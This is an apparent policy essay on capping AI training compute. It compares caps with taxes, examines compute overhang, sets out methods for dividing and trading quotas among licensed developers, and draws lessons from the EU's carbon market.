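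Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's latest model to examine Amodei's proposed pause. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's current 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

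The need for a delay depends on where safety research gets its compute. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one percentage point more. But the regulator in this model has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model rules out a long slowdown by assumption.

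### A cap or a tax

Instead of capping compute, a government could tax it and let developers decide how much to use. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches. If the regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. If the regulator misjudges that value, a cap still fixes the amount of compute, but its cost may differ from what the regulator expected. A tax fixes the cost, so the error changes how much compute developers use instead.

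In Weitzman's analysis, a cap does better than a tax if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the value of each extra unit to companies falls, and a tax does better if the reverse is true.

Suppose the invented regulator wants 5 units of compute a year, where a unit is 10^27 FLOP. With each further unit, the value of the last unit to developers falls by $1 billion and its harm rises by $4 billion. A breakthrough then makes every unit worth $5 billion more. The best amount rises to 6 units, but developers under the tax expand to 10. The cap is therefore one unit too low, and the tax allows four units too many. If the harm of the last unit rose by only $0.25 billion with each further unit, the best amount would be 9 units. The cap would then be four units too low, and the tax would allow only one too many.

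Harm from AI may well rise steeply past some point. If a model becomes good enough to automate AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and an AI takeover could not be undone. A single training run might be enough to produce a dangerous model. With carbon dioxide, by contrast, one year's extra tonnes barely change the harm per tonne, because warming depends on emissions built up over decades. Economists often prefer to tax it for that reason.

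But Weitzman's condition concerns the harm the regulator expects, and nobody knows where the dangerous point lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 500 × 10^27 FLOP, each extra unit in that range adds about the same expected harm, so expected marginal harm is nearly flat even though actual harm jumps at the dangerous point. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour a cap by itself either, because in Weitzman's basic case it affects a cap and a price equally.

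The better argument for a cap probably comes from developers' demand for compute. Their spending plans suggest that they would gladly use many times more compute at around today's price. If so, their demand curve is shallow, and a tax set slightly too low would allow a great deal of extra training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes combining a hard cap on R&D compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. This makes sense when the regulator is sure that risk rises sharply past some level of compute but unsure what that level is.

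### Chips that pile up under the cap

The most serious objection to a long-lasting cap on training is that it might make things worse when it ends. If companies keep buying chips that they are not allowed to use for frontier development, a compute overhang builds up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to faster progress later only if somebody lifts or evades it suddenly and progress can then catch up with where it would have been without the cap.

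Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could lead to a much faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing, roughly fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. Compute would then be about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033, and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

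Forethought adds that companies would have published algorithms that the deal forbids them to use, and a defector could adopt these almost at once. More countries and companies would have enough compute to try to build superintelligence. Each would know that a rival could do so within a week, and so would be tempted to go first.

The figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate across four tenfold changes in compute, and the speed-up is uncertain even for one. If the speed-up per tenfold is 3.5 or 8, the two ends of the range for compute cuts, the 2040 figure becomes 150 or about 4,000. Any of these would be alarming. How much the overhang matters also depends on the alternative. Forethought notes that if an explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one later adds little harm. If the risk in 2030 were 10%, and there were too few chips for an explosion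 at all, the overhang could make things much worse.

Plan A acknowledges the danger and puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. It still favours more chips, arguing that governments can guard chips, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. It also argues that plentiful compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as large models that reason in readable text. As a safeguard, it would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running.

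Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The victim might also refuse to act. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both would lose their data centres, factories and robots, and the Americans could already have copied their best models elsewhere. China would also fall further behind the United States, since in 2040 it would have more than half as much compute under Plan A but only a tenth as much in the reserves that survive.

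Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This leaves less room for a sudden jump in capabilities if the deal fails, and governments could allow more chips later, which is much easier than destroying chips that people have come to depend on. The drawbacks are that software can leak and that smaller models may reason in ways people can't read. Forethought leans towards starting this way but isn't sure. Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to put the chips under inspection instead, so that people could keep using today's models.

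An overhang is less of a risk under a purely national quota because, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, the United States could slow down alone for only about a year before China caught up. Forethought calculates that one year of fivefold chip growth would make a later explosion about three times faster.

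## Dividing the cap among licensed developers

A hypothetical regulator has a cap of 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year to divide among five licensed developers, each of whom wants more than a fifth of it. It could give them equal quotas, base quotas on past use (grandfathering) or efficiency (benchmarking), or auction allowances. If several countries shared one cap, each government could take a share and divide it among its own developers.

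If developers can't trade allowances, the way the cap is divided determines what each of them can build. Trading makes it mostly a question of who gets the money, because developers can sell allowances they received for free. Today's leaders would probably accept grandfathering more readily than any other method, but it is also the easiest to manipulate.

### Equal quotas and grandfathering

Under grandfathering, each developer receives its past use multiplied by a common factor:

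quota = scaling factor × use in the reference year

Suppose the five licensees used a total of 20 × 10^27 FLOP for development in the reference year. The cap is a quarter of that, so the factor is 0.25. The last column shows what happens if A uses an extra 4 × 10^27 FLOP that year. All figures in the table are in units of 10^27 FLOP.

| Licensee | Reference-year use | Equal quota | Grandfathered quota | Grandfathered quota if A inflates its baseline |
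| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

Equal quotas cut A's development compute by 87.5% and D's by half. Grandfathering keeps the leaders in front, even though it cuts every developer's compute by the same 75%, because it leaves A with enough for two training runs of 10^27 FLOP and C, D and E without enough for one. Equal quotas suit a government that wants to spread access, although they also let five developers reach the frontier instead of two.

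Under equal quotas, a developer can't raise its quota by using more compute, before or after the start date, but it has a strong incentive to get a licence, or two under different names. A sixth licensee would cut everyone's quota to 0.83 × 10^27 FLOP, so the existing five would have good reason to oppose it.

A new developer has no past use, so under grandfathering it gets nothing unless the regulator keeps a reserve. The European Union kept one when it began capping carbon dioxide. NS Energy reported that 21 governments set aside about 73 million allowances a year for new plants or for auction, roughly 4% of their total. In the invented country, 4% would be 0.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of one large run. A new cement works can use a small number of carbon allowances, but a new frontier developer would need about 20% of the cap for one large run.

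### Inflating the baseline

A's extra 4 × 10^27 FLOP raises its share of past use from 40% to 50% and its quota by a quarter, or 0.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which the other four developers lose. The extra computing would occupy about 320,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation. It is eight times the increase in A's quota, but A gets the larger quota every year for as long as the baseline stands, and in the meantime it has trained better models. A might not even need more chips, because it could reclassify some customer work as development or count its operations in whichever way gives the highest total.

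The other developers can make the same calculation. If all five increased their reference-year use by half, their shares would not change, but they would have used an additional 10 × 10^27 FLOP on development, equal to two years of the cap, just before a slowdown was due to start.

Regulators could base quotas on a year that has already ended, but their choice of year would favour some developers over others. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If two companies started with equal spending and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would get 50% of their combined quota based on the first year's spending and 57% based on the next year's.

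Old records may also be poor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outsiders know even less about how much of that was used for development. The EU had the same problem when it set up its Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 and makes power stations and factories surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Nobody had needed to collect emissions data for exactly those plants before. According to Ellerman and Buchner's *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2006), governments relied largely on figures that companies volunteered in a hurry, and companies had an incentive to settle any doubts in favour of higher emissions, although officials cross-checked the figures and companies watched their competitors' claims. A compute regulator would do better to start collecting audited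 figures well before anyone expects a cap.

Updating the baseline every year would keep the data current but create a worse problem. A developer that left part of its quota unused would get a smaller one the following year, so it would run unnecessary work to use up its quota.

### Benchmarks

Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, which most carbon markets use for free allowances:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

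For a steel mill, output is tonnes of steel and the benchmark is a target for emissions per tonne. If the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a mill that makes 1 million tonnes gets 1.5 million allowances. If it emits 1.3 tonnes per tonne, it can sell 200,000 of them, and if it emits 1.8, it has to buy 300,000 more. Regulators base the benchmark on relatively efficient producers, such as the best 10% for each product. The assistance factor is normally 1. Regulators can raise it to stop a company from moving abroad, or lower it for a company that broke the rules the year before.

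In Bornstein and Bedi's version, output is the FLOP a company uses to serve customers, and the benchmark is the power needed per FLOP. A company that matches the benchmark can go on as before. One that needs half as much power per FLOP can sell half its allowances or serve twice as many customers. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances because if OpenAI got the same amount as a small company such as Harvey AI, it would have to turn away many of its hundreds of millions of users.

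They exempt training from the cap because they fear that capping all FLOP would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They also point out that inference brings in most of the revenue at companies like OpenAI, and cite research that inference causes a disproportionate share of AI's emissions.

The formula doesn't cap output, so the total number of allowances rises whenever companies do more work. Suppose every company replaced its H100s with the more efficient GB200s, and the regulator cut the benchmark by 43% to match. If inference tripled over the same period, total allowances would still rise by about 70%.

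Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would use fewer FLOP under their scheme. They assume that a company using x FLOP loses x^(−k) from its AI model's errors, which shrink as x grows, and pays a for each FLOP. The company minimizes its total cost at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each FLOP also uses up an allowance worth b, the cost per FLOP rises to a + b and the company uses fewer FLOP. With k = 1 and b equal to a, it uses 29% fewer.

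But the proof covers a single year and treats the company's allowances as fixed, whereas under the benchmark formula the FLOP a company uses this year increase its later allowances. For each FLOP, a company that exactly matches the benchmark uses up one FLOP's worth of allowances and later gets the same amount back. If the delay doesn't matter, b cancels out and the company uses as much compute as it would without the scheme. A company that beats the benchmark gains by using more. So the scheme rewards efficient hardware, but it probably wouldn't reduce FLOP.

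Benchmarking is harder to apply to AI development than to steelmaking, because AI development has no standard unit of output like a tonne of steel. If output were measured in FLOP, quotas would follow compute use. If it were measured by improvements in models, the regulator would be rewarding the progress it wanted to slow.

The assistance factor might be worth keeping as a reward for safety. If the hypothetical regulator started from equal quotas and gave A and B a factor of 1.2 for good safeguards, the quotas would total 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. It would then scale them all down to fit the cap of 5 × 10^27, leaving A and B with 1.11 × 10^27 each and the others with 0.93 × 10^27 each. Christoph's discount for safer developers needs a similar correction, because if all five licensees earned a 20% discount, permits for 5 × 10^27 FLOP would cover 6.25 × 10^27.

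### Auctions

The hypothetical regulator could instead auction the cap in 50 lots of 10^26 FLOP. It would accept the highest bids until the lots ran out and charge every winner the lowest accepted bid. If that bid were $200 million, the government would collect $10 billion. At that price, grandfathering would give A allowances worth $4 billion and D allowances worth $1 billion.

Auctions remove the reason to inflate a baseline, since a developer's quota no longer depends on its past compute use. New developers can bid on the same terms as established ones. Every licensee also has a reason not to waste compute it has paid for.

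The drawback of an auction is that the richest bidders can buy the most. Google can pay for allowances out of its advertising profits, while a smaller developer would have to raise the money from investors. The regulator could limit each bidder to, say, 15 lots, which would guarantee at least four winners if every lot sold. An auction also allocates compute to whoever expects to profit most from it, and that may not be the most careful developer, so the licence conditions have to deal with safety separately.

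Companies will object to paying for something they used to do freely, and may threaten to leave. Bornstein and Bedi recommend free allowances for that reason. A government could start by auctioning a small share of the cap and increase that share every year.

### Shares for states

An international cap would probably have to be divided among governments, because a country is unlikely to let a foreign regulator decide which of its developers get quota. Plan A comes closest to proposing a split between countries, although it concerns chips, not a yearly allowance of FLOP. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

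Plan A's division would be a large change from the present path. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11%, measured by power capacity. It assumes that China will have 15% by 2031, with about 5% for Europe and 11% for other countries, which would leave the United States with roughly 69%. Plan A would give the United States about half that share and nearly triple the combined share of countries other than the United States and China.

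These middle powers get compute in return for joining. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the AI Futures Project's prediction that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company. The reserve chips that would survive if the deal collapsed are split by the old balance, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest, so in effect the plan grandfathers the reserves and leaves everything else to negotiation.

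Forethought objects that this brings China much closer to the United States, making China more likely to win if the deal fails and a race begins. It would prefer a version that keeps more of the current American lead. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that holds it at a tenth of the American total.

Dividing the cap can also leave some shares too small for a large run. If the hypothetical cap were international and followed Plan A's split, the United States would get 1.75 × 10^27 FLOP, China 1.0 × 10^27 and the rest 2.25 × 10^27. If six other countries divided their part equally, each would get 0.375 × 10^27 FLOP, so they would need to pool their shares to do one large run.

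Each government would still have to choose one of the methods above to divide its share among its own developers, and could favour a national champion. That matters less if the international total is fixed, which it was not in the first phase of the EU's emissions trading system.

### The EU's first phase, 2005 to 2007

The EU's system began with a three-year trial from 2005 to 2007. Each government wrote a national allocation plan, which set the country's total and each plant's share. Governments started from recent emissions and projected what companies would emit during the trial. The overall cap was the sum of the national totals. Governments had a reason to be generous, because extra allowances helped their own industry while the harm from a weaker cap was spread across every country. The European Commission could demand changes, and it cut 290 million allowances from the plans over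 the three years. EU law also required governments to give away at least 95% of allowances.

Traders knew how many CO2 allowances existed, but they didn't know total emissions until governments began publishing them in spring 2006. The allowance price closed at €29.20 on Monday 24 April. The next day, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations. Announcements from France, Spain and part of Belgium followed, and by Friday the price was €13.35.

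In 2005, plants held 2,088 million allowances and emitted 2,007 million tonnes, a surplus of about 4%, according to Ellerman and Buchner. The balance varied widely by country and sector. Lithuania's plants had about twice as many allowances as they needed, while British plants emitted 18% more than their allocation. Power stations were slightly short overall, and iron and steel plants had about 20% to spare.

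A surplus doesn't prove that governments issued too many allowances, because companies may have cut their emissions to sell some. Ellerman and Buchner therefore define over-allocation as issuing more than plants would have emitted without the scheme. Nobody can observe that amount, so they projected the companies' baseline figures forward, allowing for economic growth and the trend in emissions per unit of output. They estimated from this that plants had cut emissions by about 144 million tonnes, or 7%. If the baselines were 5% too high in western Europe and 12% too high in the east, there was no reduction, but they thought a bias that large was unlikely. They concluded that the real cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes, and that over-allocation was perhaps as much as 100 million allowances.

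With the 2006 data added, Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions over the two years were about 3% below allowances. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used older industrial emissions data to estimate what emissions would have been without the scheme. They estimated that over the three years of the first phase, over-allocation was about 376 million allowances, or 6%, and the scheme cut emissions by only about 107 million tonnes, or 1.8%. They also found that emissions in some places were higher than they would have been without the scheme, possibly because companies expected higher emissions to earn them more allowances later.

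By the end of 2007, first-phase allowances were worth almost nothing, because companies couldn't carry them into the next phase.

Free carbon allowances had brought power companies windfall profits. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so when an allowance for one tonne sells for €20, each megawatt-hour uses allowances that the company could have sold for €18. Companies therefore added much of the allowance price to the price of electricity, even though free allowances covered about 98% of the sector's emissions. Developers with free compute allowances could profit in much the same way, since a binding cap would make the best models scarcer and more expensive.

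In 2013, the EU replaced the national plans with a single cap that falls every year, and began requiring most power companies to buy their allowances at auction. Industrial plants still received some free allowances based on benchmarks, but these counted toward the cap. Christoph reports that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47% since 2005. Subsidies for renewable energy and the 2008 recession also contributed, and the recession left a new surplus of allowances that the EU later had to absorb.

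### How over-allocation of compute would show

Suppose the five developers tell the regulator that they will need 30 × 10^27 FLOP next year. The regulator sets the cap at 25 × 10^27, believing this will cut compute use by a sixth. But the developers exaggerated, and would have used only 22 × 10^27 without a cap. At the end of the year, 3 × 10^27 FLOP of allowances are left over, their price is close to zero, and every developer has trained the models it planned.

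Leftover allowances alone would be weak evidence of over-allocation, as they were in Europe. Ellerman and Buchner suggest dividing the net surplus across all plants by the combined surplus of the plants that had one. Lithuania scored 1.0, because almost none of its plants were short. In the invented country, if A were short by 0.2 × 10^27 FLOP and the others together had 0.5 × 10^27 to spare, the ratio would be 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which Ellerman and Buchner treat as a relatively low bar for suspecting over-allocation. If all five had spare allowances, the ratio would be 1.0 and the case for over-allocation would be much stronger.

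The price can also be misleading. European carbon allowances cost €29 when there were already too many of them, because traders hadn't seen the emissions data. A compute regulator could avoid this by publishing total use every quarter. If it banned trade, there would be no price, and it would have to rely on unused quotas and training plans. Auditors could compare the runs each developer scheduled before the cap with the runs it carried out.

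In Europe's carbon market, a surplus of about 4% halved the price of allowances within a week. Developers' compute can triple in a year, so forecasts of what they will need could easily be wrong by much more than 4%. A regulator that wants to slow development would be safer basing the cap on the risk it will accept rather than on what developers say they need.

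## Deciding whether quotas may be traded

However the regulator divides the cap, some licensees will hold allowances that are worth more to others. Letting them trade leaves the total unchanged and makes both sides of each sale better off. If the cap is meant to save energy, that is a good reason to allow unrestricted trade. If it is meant to slow AI development, trade can work against it by giving one company enough compute to train a model that no licensee could otherwise have trained. In that case, the regulator should probably ban trade at first, or allow it only with a limit on how much each licensee may hold.

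### The gains from trade

Dales (1968), in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, proposed "markets in pollution rights", in which polluters could buy and sell permission to pollute. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved that such a market could meet a pollution target at the lowest total cost. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of the idea, explains that each firm cuts pollution until cutting one more tonne would cost as much as buying an allowance. Cutting one more tonne then costs every firm the same, so no further trade would save money.

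The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose licensees A and E each have a quota of 10^27 FLOP, or ten lots of 10^26. After the cost of using the compute, an eleventh lot would earn A $60 million, while E's tenth lot earns E only $20 million. If E sells that lot to A for $40 million, each company gains $20 million, for a total gain of $40 million.

Now suppose each further lot is worth $3 million less to A and costs E $3 million more to give up. The joint gain then falls by $6 million with each trade, from $34 million on the second to $4 million on the seventh. An eighth trade would lose money, so they stop when A has 17 lots and E has 3. Together they are $154 million better off, and they still hold 20 lots between them.

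If A had started with all 20 lots, E would have bought three, and they would again have ended with 17 and 3. Tietenberg (2003), in *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*, calls this result of Montgomery's "remarkable", because it lets a government choose the initial allocation for fairness or political support without making the final one less efficient. The initial allocation still matters to the companies, because at $40 million a lot, E receives $280 million if it starts with 10 lots and pays $120 million if it starts with none.

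Trade can also make a strict cap easier to agree on. Tietenberg reports that American regulators used the savings from trade to negotiate tougher air-pollution targets, and that environmental groups could buy sulphur allowances and retire them. An AI safety charity could do the same with compute allowances. Trade would help small licensees too. If D and E each had half the allowances needed for a large training run, one could buy the other's.

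Plan A includes a similar market, but for permits to build chips and robots. The government would auction the permits, pay the proceeds to the public and let companies trade the permits freely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on chips and robots combined with a universal basic income, but notes that permits would be harder to evade than the tax because companies pay before they build. Unrestricted trading is less dangerous in Plan A than under a compute quota alone, because Plan A separately limits how capable any company's models may be.

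### Why it matters who uses the allowances

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it, because the gas mixes evenly in the air. Many other pollutants do most of their harm close to their source. *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (Tietenberg, 1995) describes how trading permits can create "hot spots", places where pollution becomes unacceptably high even though the regional total is within its limit.

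Trading can concentrate compute in one company. If the five licensees each have 10^27 FLOP, the largest training run any of them can do is 10^27 FLOP. If one buys all the others' allowances, it can do a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. With algorithmic efficiency improving threefold a year, a company limited to 10^27 FLOP would take about a year and a half to match that run.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy" for risk. Two licensees can use equal allowances and create very different risks if, for example, one has much better security or is training a model already close to automating AI research.

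Concentration also speeds up the leader. In his main scenario, Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. On that assumption, one licensee with the whole cap would advance about 2.2 times as fast as each of five licensees with equal shares, if all started from equally good models. Gan models a single lab and does not consider trade, but in his model danger rises with capability, so a faster leader would reach dangerous levels sooner.

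Concentrating quotas in fewer companies might sometimes reduce the danger. If a run of 10^27 FLOP were enough to produce a dangerous model, equal quotas would permit five dangerous runs by five companies, some more careless than others. Trade could cut that to one. But the company that buys the quotas, like the winner of an auction, might not be the most careful developer.

A regulator could deal with hot spots by lowering the total, but that is expensive. If it wanted no training run above 10^27 FLOP and had no other rule, it would have to set the total at 10^27, a fifth of its planned size, because one company could buy the whole quota. Air-pollution regulators had the same problem. Tietenberg collected studies comparing simple permit markets with conventional rules that met the same air-quality standards. For particulates in the lower Delaware Valley, the market cost an eleventh as much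 as the rules. For nitrogen dioxide in Chicago, it cost more than twice as much, because distant polluters had to make large cuts that did little for the worst-affected places.

The gains in the invented country are also small beside the harm a cap is meant to prevent. If trading raised the yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion by about one in 65,000, the expected loss would cancel out a gain of $154 million a year. If the companies valued compute a hundred times more highly, the break-even increase would be about one in 650. Nobody can estimate the effect of trade on risk anywhere near that precisely, which is a reason to start cautiously.

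### Ways to limit trade

The regulator could ban trade, limit how many allowances a licensee may hold, or make some trades more expensive than others. The table shows what A and E would do under several rules, using the same values as before.

| Rule | Lots A can use | Lots E can use | Joint gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 10 | 10 | $0 |
| Free trade | 17 | 3 | $154 million |
| No licensee may hold more than 15 lots | 15 | 5 | $140 million |
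| No licensee may hold more than 12 lots | 12 | 8 | $74 million |
| A must buy two lots for each one it uses | 12 | 6 | $19 million |

A ban on trading is simple to enforce. Its main drawback, besides the lost gains from trade, is that a licensee with a small quota can't buy enough allowances for a full training run, and nobody can use the allowances left over when a licensee cancels a project.

The limit of 15 lots keeps about nine-tenths of the gains from trading, because the first trades are the most valuable. It would also keep the cap spread across at least four licensees, as the same limit on bidders would in an auction. Some fisheries have similar limits to slow consolidation. The limit would have to count allowances saved from earlier years, or a licensee could save enough for one very large run.

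Companies could still trade quotas under a separate ceiling on each run. Tietenberg calls this approach "regulatory tiering". Under American sulphur regulation, for example, power companies can buy allowances from anywhere in the country but must still obey local air-quality rules. A ceiling on each AI run would not limit the total compute used for experiments and other development work, though. A licensee that bought the whole cap could stay under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run while doing five times as many experiments as before. The ceiling would still guard against a single enormous run, but the holding limit does more to slow the leader's research.

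Trading ratios make a buyer surrender more than one allowance for each unit it uses. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a company offsetting new pollution had to buy 1.1 units of reductions for each unit it added if the seller was within 2 miles, 1.2 if the seller was between 2 and 15 miles away, and 2 if it was farther. A compute regulator could base the ratio on the buyer's position, with a higher ratio for the leading developer. At 2 to 1, A would have to buy four lots from E to use two. The total would shrink by 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but almost all the gains from trade would disappear. Tietenberg also found that suitable ratios change as the pattern of pollution changes. In AI the lead can pass from one company to another within months, so the regulator would have to keep revising the ratios.

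Instead of setting different ratios, the regulator could retire, say, a tenth of every lot sold, whoever bought it. That would be easier to administer and would tighten the cap a little with each sale. But it would not specifically deter the leader from buying, and it would discourage harmless trades as much as dangerous ones.

Another option is to let the leader sell but not buy. Under a similar smog rule in the American Clean Air Act, the most polluted areas could sell reductions to cleaner areas but couldn't buy from them. If A and E had equal quotas, this rule would stop them from trading. If A had started with all 20 lots, it could still sell three to E. One-way trade therefore suits grandfathered quotas better than equal ones.

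Finally, the regulator could approve trades one by one. The US Environmental Protection Agency normally required companies that traded with distant plants to show that air quality would not suffer, and the modelling could cost more than the trade was worth. The cost of review would matter less for compute, because companies would make only a few large trades a year. A $5 million review would take only a small part of a $154 million gain. The harder problem is that companies would lobby over each decision, and a government could use approvals to favour particular companies.

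According to Tietenberg's earlier paper, regulators most often allow one-for-one trades and keep the right to block individual trades. In his later paper, he warns that officials worried about a new market sometimes restrict it so heavily that it never works properly. When this happens in a carbon market, companies pay much more than they need to for the same cut in emissions. Under a compute cap, restricting trade too much would probably do less harm than restricting it too little, and regulators could relax the rules once they had seen who bought what.

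### Permits weighted by risk

To work out Christoph's discount for safer developers, independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the risk that people would misuse its models, and the regulator would set a multiplier from their findings:

permits needed = FLOP used × risk multiplier

Suppose C gets a multiplier of 0.8 for its good safeguards, while B gets 1.25. With ten lots of permits each, C could use 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP and B only 0.8 × 10^27. At $40 million a lot, a developer using 10^27 FLOP would save $80 million a year by lowering its multiplier from 1 to 0.8. It could therefore justify spending up to that much a year on better safeguards, and more if the cap tightened and permits became more expensive.

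Trade between developers with different multipliers changes the total FLOP. If B sold C one lot, B would use 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP less and C 1.25 × 10^26 more. Christoph's scheme would therefore cap risk-adjusted compute, but the unadjusted total could rise. That makes sense if the multipliers are accurate. If they are wrong, trade makes the mistake worse, because a developer the evaluators have overrated needs fewer permits for the same work and can outbid its competitors.

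Better safeguards also don't remove the danger of a very large run. The regulator could make the multiplier depend on size as well, for example by requiring one permit per FLOP for the first 10^27 FLOP of a run and three for each FLOP beyond that. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 13 × 10^27 permits, far more than exist. Even a company that bought every permit under the cap could do a run of only about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

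Christoph compares his scheme to bank capital rules, which make banks fund more of their riskier assets with shareholders' money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks generally had to hold $4 million of capital against $100 million of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.6 million against the same amount of top-rated securities backed by mortgages. Banks could therefore swap the loans for the securities and cut their capital by more than half while keeping much of the risk. The companies issuing the securities also paid the agencies that rated them. Many of these securities lost much of their value in the crisis.

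AI developers could similarly look for a lenient evaluator, or concentrate on the safeguards that raise their score and neglect the rest. With only five licensees, the regulator could choose and pay the evaluators itself, which would remove the conflict of interest that the rating agencies had. But evaluators have much less practice judging AI safeguards than banks have judging loans.

Christoph recognises the problem of gaming but argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. He may be right if the alternative is no limit on compute. But a non-tradeable quota would also limit compute, and it wouldn't require anyone to score the companies' safeguards.

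### Market power among five traders

Montgomery's result assumes that no trader is large enough to move the price, but with five licensees, all of them are. Hahn (1982), in *Market power and transferable property rights*, modelled a market in which one firm can influence the price. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, explains Hahn's finding that a large buyer buys too few allowances in order to keep the price down, and a large seller sells too few in order to keep it up. The distortion disappears only if the large firm starts with exactly as many allowances as it would end up with in a competitive market.

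In the invented country, suppose A names a single price and E sells every lot that it values below that price. To buy seven lots, A would have to pay $38 million for each, and it would gain $91 million. If A bought only five, it could pay $32 million each and gain $110 million, so it buys five. E then gains only $30 million, compared with $77 million if it had sold seven lots at $40 million. The waste is small, since their joint gain falls from $154 million to $140 million. A also ends up with less compute, which a regulator trying to slow the leader might welcome.

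When every trader is large, buyers understate what allowances are worth to them and sellers overstate it, so they trade less than they should. Montero cites a market in water-pollution rights on Wisconsin's Fox River in the early 1980s, where the supposed gains from trading were large but researchers have documented only one trade, between a paper mill and a municipal wastewater plant.

A bigger worry for AI is that a company might buy allowances to keep them from a competitor. The economists Misiolek and Elder showed in 1989 that a large firm could do this to raise its rivals' costs. Montero is sceptical that the effect would show up in trading data. In his numerical example, the large firm also cuts its output to raise prices, which frees allowances, and its trades end up the same as they would if it had no motive to hurt rivals. He warns that this result depends on the details of each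 market.

Hoarding is more attractive in frontier AI because training a competitive model takes a minimum amount of compute. If that minimum is 10^27 FLOP and E has exactly that much, A can stop E from training one by buying a single lot. E would know this and ask for a high price, but it might accept A's offer if it were short of cash. A holding limit reduces the risk. The regulator could also require licensees to offer unused allowances for sale before the end of the year.

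Montero finds little evidence of serious market power in existing permit markets. Four companies received 43% of the early allowances in the American sulphur market, but they bought heavily, and two studies found no sign that they had manipulated the market. This is only mildly reassuring for compute quotas, since any four licensees would hold 80% of the total if quotas were equal.

The nitrogen oxide market in southern California, where power companies received nearly a quarter of the permits, is a more worrying example. Kolstad and Wolak, whose work Montero reviews, found that generators used unusually expensive permits in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids for their electricity. They could do this because the market was thin and prices varied widely between deals. Compute allowances might change hands only a few times a year, so one odd sale could set the apparent market price. That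 is another reason not to judge the cap by the price alone. The regulator would also need to publish the terms of every trade.

Montero proposes an auction that gives large bidders a reason to bid honestly. Each company pays the value that the other bidders lose when it wins its allowances, so it can't save money by pretending to want fewer. He simulated this for five polluters on Chile's Bío-Bío river and found that they would spend $3.8 million a year on cutting pollution, compared with $11.7 million if they all had to meet the same standard. They would also pay $2.5 million for permits before any further refund. The method could also work for five AI developers, but the regulator would still need a holding limit because the auction gives the allowances to whoever values them most.

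### Renting chips and trading compute futures

AI companies already trade the use of chips, but not permission to train models. They rent chips from cloud companies and from one another, and exchanges are preparing to offer futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later date. A developer that expects to rent 100,000 chips next year could use a future to protect itself against higher rents. Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, reports that three regulated exchanges have announced competing compute products, including CME Group on 12 May, and argues that the rules for these markets haven't kept up.

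Under a quota, a licensee could serve customers with chips alone, but would need both chips and allowances to develop models. If the regulator lowered the cap, allowances would become more expensive, while chip rents might fall because developers would want fewer chips for training. A futures contract on chip rents would therefore be poor protection against a rise in the price of allowances.

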